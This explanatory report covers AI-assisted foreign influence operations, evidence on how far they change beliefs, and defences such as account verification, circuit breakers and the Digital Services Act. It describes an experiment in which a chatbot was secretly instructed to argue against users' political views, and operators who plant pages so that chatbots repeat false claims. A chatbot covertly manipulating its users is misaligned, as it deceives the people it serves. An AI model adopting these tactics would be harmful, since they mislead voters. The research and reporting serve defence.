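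An attacker who wants to spread one false claim through a chatbot benefits if the chatbot is accurate about everything else. An attacker who wants to destroy trust in the chatbot would prefer obvious mistakes, and can gain even if nobody believes them. In the NPR test, chatbots handled foreign propaganda better than search engines did, so a user who gave up on chatbots and went back to search engines might see more of it.

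## How much do these operations change beliefs?

Every participant in the experiments in the previous section saw misleading material, but real operations have to find their own audience and often reach hardly anyone. A message can therefore be very persuasive in an experiment and still have almost no effect on what people across a country believe.

### From posts to lasting change

Reports on influence operations often confuse four quantities:

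- Output is how much an operation publishes.
- Reach is how many people see it.
- Persuasion per exposure is how far seeing it moves a person's opinion.
- Lasting change is how far the opinion of the whole population has moved months later.

The last one depends on reach and persuasion, and on how quickly the effect fades:

people lastingly changed = people reached × net share persuaded × share of the effect that lasts

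Suppose an operation publishes 100,000 posts in a country with 5 million voters, and 20,000 voters see them. If the posts are as persuasive as the most effective chatbot conversation described below, which moved support for a policy by 21 percentage points, 4,200 people change their minds. If 14% of the effect lasts, as in another experiment below, about 590 people, or 0.012% of the electorate, still hold the new view months later. Publishing more posts would increase these numbers only if more voters saw them.

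A weak effect on a large audience can change more minds. If a company secretly changed a chatbot that half the voters use, and this moved their opinions by only 1 point, 25,000 people would change their minds. After the same fading, 3,500 of them would still hold their new opinion, about six times as many as in the first case.

### What the exposed operations reached

OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in August 2026, then a second Russian operation and an Iranian one in October. Each Russian operation ran a fake research institute, so they are easy to confuse.

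OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), covers the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars as its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Those posts typically got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

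One operator had made logos for a dozen such channels. If each had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers, the twelve would have 120,000 to 240,000 subscriptions in total. The number of readers is probably much lower, since one person can follow several channels and many subscribers don't read every post.

OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, calls the second Russian operation "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark ran the Social Research Center, which employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Its operators also made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

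The operators also wrote that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching operation it has found, because a political figure publicly responded to it.

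OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five of the six-level Breakout Scale and the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The scale measures how far a story travels, from one platform to several, then to the news media and public figures. It doesn't measure how many people saw the story or whether they believed it. The Polish politician would probably have disliked Bandera without the Russian operation, so a high score in this case is compatible with no change of opinion.

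The operators' own reports are poor evidence of their success, because operators write them to impress their superiors. OpenAI found that the operators had sometimes taken credit for events they didn't cause.

About a dozen outlets published or republished articles by the invented reporters of Bogus Bylines, the Iranian scheme, between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation's social media comments got few likes, views or replies, but one of the outlets had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. That number is an upper limit on the audience there, and nobody has published how many followers saw the articles. Even so, OpenAI concluded that operations that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

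Most of the other operations that OpenAI has reported did worse. None of the five it described in May 2024 scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). A Russian operation that OpenAI described in 2025 made short videos with several AI tools, but its main X account aimed at Africa had 172 followers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that posted about data centres and tariffs. One group rated only Category One, and most of its posts got little or no visible engagement.

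OpenAI can find only the operations that use its products, so these are not a fair sample. The Talarico videos show that a single fake can get up to 850,000 views in a day, but view and follower counts leave out people who see the material through a chatbot. Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta found operators linked to the Burke Institute had tried to place invented papers on real academic sites. If a chatbot retrieved one of those papers, nobody outside the company that runs it would know how many users read the answer.

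### AI against skilled human persuaders

A single long conversation can have a large persuasive effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid people in Britain to discuss a policy by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

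| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in these comparisons, whether laypeople or debaters, beat the AI's average.

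The AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children before, increased it by 7 pence.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost at once, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and experimental conditions with more claims were generally more persuasive.

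Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were nearly as likely to suspect an honest persuader of making things up as a dishonest one. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't vary accuracy directly, but they suggest that a liar could be about as persuasive as someone telling the truth.

Most of the change faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months after the conversation.

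### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The conversations in that study took a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid to have them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups.

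For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

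The researchers treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although a more sensitive three-question measure did show a small effect.

The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 12% of the scale's range, which agrees well with the shift of about 13 points out of 100 in the British study. The 21-point figure measures how many people changed sides, so a smaller shift on the scale can produce it if many people start near the middle.

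The covert effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The researchers had chosen the subject because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. When it still came up too rarely, they added prompts to the home page that encouraged users to discuss the economy.

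But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest openings, but they weren't more persuaded.

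Timing probably exaggerates the gap between the covert effect of 1 point and the open conversation's effect of 21. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. If the 21 points faded as much as the effect did in Britain, about 3 would remain after several months. Among users who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, though this comparison wasn't randomised.

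Users exposed to the covert persuasion also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that used stronger persuasion would presumably lose more users.

The experiment is good evidence about a company that secretly instructs its own chatbot, but weaker evidence about an outsider who plants web pages. A user who asks Gemini whether anyone has accused Talarico has already raised the subject, so Gemini can repeat the planted claim right away. But such questions are a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that, in the last week of September 2026, 0.51% of American conversations with its Claude chatbot concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

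### Experiments on feeds

Recommenders don't have to wait for an opportunity to influence people, because people scroll through whatever the feed contains. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed real feeds on X without the company's help. About 1,250 volunteers used a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts hostile to the other party or to democracy, and the extension moved them up the feed for some users and down for others.

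Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in American public opinion. The result is striking for ten days, but it concerns feelings rather than belief in any claim, and ten days is too short to tell whether the change would grow or fade.

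In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several subjects, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. They didn't change their party or feel more hostile to the other side.

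Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This may also help explain why Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found no detectable change in political attitudes when they moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. The algorithm could already have shaped whom those users followed.

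Both experiments on X measured the effect of controlling the ranking of a whole feed. An operator with fake accounts can move only some posts, so an attack should have a much smaller effect. The posts in the experiments also came mostly from real people. The results show that ranking can change attitudes, and they give a rough upper limit for what an outsider could achieve in a similar period.

### The Russian accounts of 2016

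The best study of a past campaign found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked the accounts that about 1,500 Americans followed with surveys that the same people answered during the election campaign.

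The pattern of exposure makes this plausible. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the most exposed users were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. People also saw far more content from ordinary news organisations and politicians than from the operation.

The study has several limits, some of which the researchers point out. It covered Twitter but not Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also active, or the hacked Democratic emails that Russia leaked to the press. It counted people as exposed if a post could have appeared in their timeline, because the researchers couldn't tell who had read it. The researchers also didn't assign people to see Russian posts, so hidden differences between the exposed and unexposed could have masked an effect. And 1% of 1,500 is 15 people, too few to reveal much about the effects of heavy exposure.

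Eady and colleagues would also have missed a small effect. Even with a randomised experiment and 2,566 final responses, Velez and colleagues could measure a vote only to within about 2.7 points either way. The Eady study had fewer people and no random assignment. Its result is strong evidence against the claim that Russian tweets transformed the election, but it can't exclude a shift of a few tenths of a point.

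Evidence on the Romanian election is even weaker, because nobody has compared voters who saw the TikTok videos with similar voters who didn't.

### Is the danger overstated?

Many researchers think that fears about influence operations go beyond the evidence. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023), in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, argue that people often mistake the number of falsehoods, or of clicks on them, for the number of people who believe them. On this view, AI mainly increases output, which was already plentiful, while attention is scarce. Most people also have other sources, and those who seek out propaganda tend to agree with it already.

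If that is right, more AI-written posts should barely increase reach, large field experiments should keep finding effects close to zero, and campaigns should have the least effect on the opinions of the people most exposed to them. The Burke Institute's low view counts, the covert-persuasion experiment and the 2016 study all fit these predictions.

Alarm about disinformation may also do harm. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) found that Americans who read alarming accounts of disinformation became less satisfied with democracy and more supportive of strict limits on online speech. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation, and found that they made people less likely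 to believe true claims as well as false ones. An operator who wants to destroy trust could therefore benefit from news reports that exaggerate the operation's success.

That is a reason to report operations accurately rather than keep quiet about them. A warning that readers can no longer believe anything online gives them a reason to doubt their newspaper, unlike a report that a Russian website copied 34 of 36 articles and got few views.

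The opposing view is that averages hide the cases that matter, such as close elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, fewer than the 590 people in the invented example at the start of this section. But those 590 people would all have had to live in Florida and vote according to their new opinion, and no operator can know in advance that an election will be so close.

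Broad opinion surveys can also miss effects on small groups. An operation that misleads a few schools in Peru has no visible effect on Latin American opinion, but it matters to those schools. Similarly, a false rumour might keep one town's voters at home, but a national survey of 1,500 people might include nobody from that town.

Effects may also build up slowly, or arise in ways that short experiments miss. For example, X's algorithm changed whom people followed, and they kept following those accounts after they stopped using it. If so, an operation's effect should grow over months, appear in particular groups before the average, and increase as more people get their news from chatbots and recommenders.

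The evidence that these effects grow slowly over time is mixed. The experiment on X's algorithm supports the idea, but Velez and colleagues surveyed their users every week and found no clear sign that the covert effect was increasing. They still warn that an effect as small as the one they measured could matter in a close election.

The sceptics have the better case on typical fake-account campaigns, which usually reach so few people that even excellent persuasion would change few minds. Their case is weaker when someone controls a popular chatbot or recommender, or gets a story into established media. The audience is then large, so an effect too small to notice in one person could add up to many votes.

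Surveys are unlikely to settle the rest of the dispute. An experiment designed like the one on covert persuasion would need about 37,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change in the vote. It would need about 3.7 million to have the same chance of detecting a change of a tenth of a point, which could still decide a very close election. Only the largest platforms and AI companies have that many users to study, and they would still have to find out how those users voted.

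## Which defences protect the whole chain from post to belief?

Adding a filter helps only if it catches false stories that the others miss. Suppose a false story has to get past a detector of false news, a search for coordinated accounts and a chatbot's rules about which sources to trust. If each misses 20% of false stories and their errors are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% get past all three. But if every miss is due to a single trick that beats all three, 20% get through, and two of the filters add nothing.

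Most real cases lie in between. Suppose 5% of false stories use a trick that defeats every filter, and each filter independently misses about 16% of the rest. Each filter's overall miss rate is still 20%, but together the filters miss about 5.4% of false stories, nearly seven times as many as they would if all their errors were independent. An attacker who notices which stories get through will start using the trick for all of them, and the combined miss rate will climb towards 100%.

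Defences often share weaknesses. Changes that fooled one image detector built on CLIP also fooled others, and a language model that writes calm, varied, well-referenced prose might get past all three filters in the example. A new layer therefore adds the most protection when it requires something that better writing can't provide, such as a paid phone number or a few hours' delay. Watermarks and provenance records can also help, within the limits described earlier.

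### What an attack has to earn

An attack is worth making if

chance of success × value of success > cost

Suppose a client will pay $10,000 if an operator gets a false story into X's trending list. Verifying a fake X account costs an average of 10 cents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, so 1,000 accounts cost $100 and the attack pays if it has more than a 1% chance of working. A filter that cuts the chance from 50% to 5% sounds impressive, but the operator still expects to earn $500 for an outlay of $100. If each account cost $4.93, the average price in Japan, the operator would need a 49% chance, and the same filter would make the attack a bad investment. (Real operators also pay for staff, software and replacement accounts.)

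The rule works less well for governments, which may value an election result at far more than any realistic cost. It also fails if a contractor is paid for each post, because the contractor then makes money whether or not anyone reads the posts.

The Cambridge prices are for the text-message codes that platforms send to confirm a new account. Vendors run "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes openly. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $3.24 in Australia but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require buyers to show photo ID.

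Those rules do little to protect Australians on Facebook, because an operator can register an account in a country where it's cheap and use it anywhere. On Telegram and WhatsApp, other users can see the country code of the account's phone number, so operators need local numbers. Account prices on these two apps rose by an average of 12% and 15% in the month before 61 national elections, while the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations caused the increase, though they can't tell from prices who was buying.

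National laws have a similar limit. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling Russian phone numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries. Platforms can act more widely by refusing suspicious numbers. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time, while codes from another worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used real SIM cards or virtual numbers, which are easier to block.

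### Proving that an account is a real person

A stricter check would require each account to belong to a different person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that an applicant is a real person and gives them a digital credential. A platform can then ask for cryptographic proof that a user holds a valid credential, without learning whose it is. If the platform allows one account per credential, an operator who wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 people.

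No large platform has tested such a system against real operators, so the evidence that it would reduce manipulation is indirect and consists mostly of the reasoning above about costs. The system would also have some predictable weaknesses. If people rented out their credentials for $5 each, 1,000 accounts would cost $5,000, which is 50 times the current price but affordable for a state. Cyborg propaganda, in which real supporters publish AI-written posts, would pass the check without any cheating.

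Credentials also put privacy at risk. To stop one person from collecting several, an issuer has to check something that is hard to duplicate. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes a system that uses iris patterns. If that data leaks, people can't change their irises as they would a password. An issuer could also refuse a refugee without documents or a critic of the government, and either would lose access to every platform that requires the credential.

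It may be better to demand more only from people who want a large audience. In *Addressing Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, Margolin and Wang (2025) suggest that these users should accept some legal liability for the harm their message could cause. Most people could still post to friends anonymously. But a whistleblower may need both anonymity and a large audience, and this rule would force them to choose.

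Platforms can also limit how often new accounts post or how widely the recommender shows their posts. Evidence on how well this works is scarce, and the Talarico case is discouraging because the operators reportedly left their account idle for a month before using it. A waiting period does force operators to set up accounts early, which gives the platform time to find a batch of fake accounts before they are used. But it also restricts genuine new users, such as an eyewitness who joins to post a real video.

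If new accounts become less useful, attackers have more reason to steal old ones. Experts interviewed for Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, a report for Britain's communications regulator, say that requiring a second proof of identity at login can greatly reduce the risk of theft but causes some inconvenience to honest users.

### Slowing down posts that spread fast

A "circuit breaker" stops a platform from recommending a fast-spreading post until someone has checked it. The post stays up, and followers can still see it. Goodman wrote in *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* that Facebook was testing such a tool in 2020.

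A small reduction in spread can have a large effect because it compounds. If each share leads to 1.2 more, the number of shares grows 38-fold in 20 rounds. If the breaker cuts that rate by a tenth, to 1.08, the number grows less than fivefold.

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, estimated the effect with a model fitted to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election.

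| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts about these stories |
| --- | --- |
| Remove all the posts after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Remove all the posts after four hours | 56% |
| Cut the rate of spread by 10% after four hours | 45% |
| Modest combination of measures | 53% |

The row for the combination is the most realistic. It applies a breaker to only 5% of the content and later removes a fifth of that. It also assumes that a prompt makes users 10% less likely to share false stories, and that the platform bans some repeat offenders. The other rows assume that the platform acts on every false story, and the benefit is much smaller if it acts on only one in five. The model covers only bursts of rapid spread, and 40% of the posts about a typical story came during its largest burst.

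Amplification may matter most where people keep to separate communities. *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026) reports simulations of a network of tight clusters in which, without intervention, stronger amplification raised the peak share of users spreading a false story from 55% to 83%. This is a reason to pause recommendations to strangers without restricting posts between friends.

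Real platforms have tried milder kinds of delay, with weaker results. On 20 October 2020, Twitter began to prompt users to add a comment when they retweeted. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, studied more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets around the change. Retweets fell by over 15% on average, but they found no larger fall for outlets with a poor record of accuracy. The fall was about 20% for left-wing outlets and 5% for right-wing ones, apparently because conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt.

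*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) reports the same pattern in a simulation in which making sharing harder reduced the number of posts but didn't improve their quality. Quality improved only when users also learned the platform's standards during the delay.

In April 2020, WhatsApp restricted users to one chat at a time when forwarding a message that had already been forwarded many times. The number of such messages fell by 70% within weeks, according to company figures in The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Because the messages are encrypted, nobody can tell how many were false. An earlier limit of five chats had done less to stop hoaxes than people hoped, according to a Brazilian study described by Poynter (2019).

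Removing shared posts altogether can leave people less informed. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes an experiment in which some Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months around the 2020 election. They saw less political news from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about the news, and their beliefs and opinions didn't detectably change.

A circuit breaker also delays true stories, which matters for an evacuation warning or a video of police violence. Attackers could exploit this by sending fake engagement to an accurate report until it trips the breaker. A platform would therefore need reviewers who can release a genuine post in minutes. But the pause gives every other defence time to work. In the Talarico case, the detector's result and the former pupil's denial came too late to affect most of the first day's views.

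### Sharing what each organisation knows

AI companies and platforms see different evidence of an operation. Outside researchers can compare several platforms, and governments have foreign intelligence. OpenAI and Meta, for example, each uncovered a different part of the Burke Institute operation. If companies share this evidence quickly, an operator who loses an account in one place is less likely to keep the others. Sharing digital fingerprints of the Talarico videos could also have helped platforms find copies sooner.

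Sharing can also bring back correlated errors. If one company wrongly lists an activist's account as fake and five others copy the list, the activist disappears from six services at once. It is safer for companies to share evidence that each can check than to share verdicts.

In the United States, much of this cooperation had weakened or ended by the 2026 midterms. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had run a war room at every federal election since 2018, where it exchanged intelligence with state and local officials. The day before the 2026 vote, The New York Times reported that CISA would be "largely absent" this time (quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* (Mannix and Clark, 2026) reports that some state authorities no longer trusted the administration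 enough to share information with CISA. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes officials and others who said that cooperation with technology companies had weakened too.

Other programmes have closed. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which had let journalists and researchers see what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation that April.

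Supporters of these closures argue that officials had used such contacts to push platforms into censoring lawful opinions. The Supreme Court didn't settle the question in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), because it ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing. The objection is strongest when a government asks platforms to remove Americans' posts. It is much weaker when a government tells a platform that a foreign intelligence service runs certain accounts, which a programme could do without asking for any removals. The work that remains in late 2026 depends largely on voluntary reports from companies such as OpenAI and on private investigators such as Graphika.

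### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has made some of this work compulsory. Its Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Each company must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. It must also pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine companies that breach them.

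In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of search engines, so the same law now covers both the recommender that spreads a false story and the chatbot that later repeats it.

Enforcement has so far concentrated on other matters. The most relevant fine is the Commission's first, €120 million against X in December 2025, for selling blue checkmarks that users could mistake for proof of identity and for obstructing researchers' access to data. Larger fines, of €550 million against the shopping site AliExpress (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026) and €200 million against its competitor Temu, concerned illegal products. Temu now has to examine whether sellers manipulate its features, including its recommender, to promote illegal goods (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). The inquiry into TikTok and the Romanian election is still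 open after two years.

The most informative case about risk assessment dates from 3 December 2026, when the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-made impersonations of public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission says the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, and that Meta did not take adequate measures against fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk. Meta can still contest this. If the Commission is right, a company can describe the same danger every year without doing much about it, so the duty to assess risks achieves little without enforcement. The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers and exchange warning signs with banks.

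Critics object that such laws encourage platforms to delete too much. Suppose leaving up an illegal post costs a platform $100 in expected penalties, while deleting a lawful one costs $1 in lost advertising. The platform then saves money by deleting any post with more than about a 1% chance of being illegal.

The DSA limits the incentive to over-delete in several ways. Fines under these extra duties punish failures in a company's system, not single mistakes, and companies must also assess risks to free expression. The Act doesn't outlaw falsehoods that are otherwise legal. Users can also appeal, and in November the Commission accepted Meta's promises to make its complaints system easier to use, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). But a successful appeal may restore a post after its audience has moved on, and simpler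 reporting also helps groups that file false reports. The incentive to over-delete still exists, but there is little direct evidence of how far the DSA has increased it.

### Publishing before the void fills

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that measures aimed at readers pose less risk to free expression and depend less on technology companies, although changes to platforms may be more effective.

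Reliable early reporting helps at several points in the chain, because search engines can rank it, chatbots can cite it and volunteers can link to it in notes. Even before the facts are settled, a page covering where a rumour started, what reporters have checked and what they still don't know gives a chatbot a better source than the rumour. Officials can sometimes publish before a rumour starts. For example, a page published before the Los Angeles primary, explaining how the county reports late votes in batches, could have countered the false claim about 24,000 ballots.

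The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, chatbots never cited the Pravda network on false claims that major outlets had widely debunked, but those claims were also better known. Nobody has randomly assigned some rumours to receive early coverage and compared the results. Early coverage can also spread a rumour that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so a newsroom has to judge whether people are already searching for it.

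### Teaching people to check sources

Professional fact-checkers usually leave a suspicious page and look up what others say about the source, rather than study the page closely. This habit is called lateral reading. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts it with the older practice of having students check the page itself against a long checklist, which a well-made fake can pass.

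The best evidence on longer courses is a trial with 13,500 pupils in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025, *Countering Misinformation Early*). Pupils in some villages took four 90-minute classes on health misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework, while pupils in the other villages took English lessons.

| Ability to tell true from false information | Effect (standard deviations) | Where an average pupil would now rank |
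| --- | --- | --- |
| Soon after the course | 0.32 | 63rd percentile |
| Four months later | 0.26 | 60th percentile |
| Political news, four months later | 0.31 | 62nd percentile |

The political result is the most impressive, because the course had covered only health. About four-fifths of the original effect remained after four months, though the follow-up tested only 2,059 participants. Nobody knows how much remains after several years. The course had no overall effect on pupils' willingness to act against misinformation.

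Six hours of teaching seem to work better than a quick lesson. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* tested a short list of tips in the United States and India. According to Amar and colleagues, the tips helped urban, English-speaking Indians online but had no effect when given face to face, and a one-hour training session in India also failed. Length may not be the whole explanation, because the six-hour Bihar course also had the authority of a state agency, and students took it with their classmates.

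Lateral reading works better for judging an unfamiliar website than for checking a two-hour-old story, because other pages about the story may only repeat the claim. Using it to check breaking news therefore depends on reporters having already filled the data void.

Schools also don't reach most voters. *Citizens Versus the Internet* points out that such education is slow and unlikely to engage older people. But in the Bihar trial, the parents of pupils who took the course also became better at telling true information from false, without attending a class.
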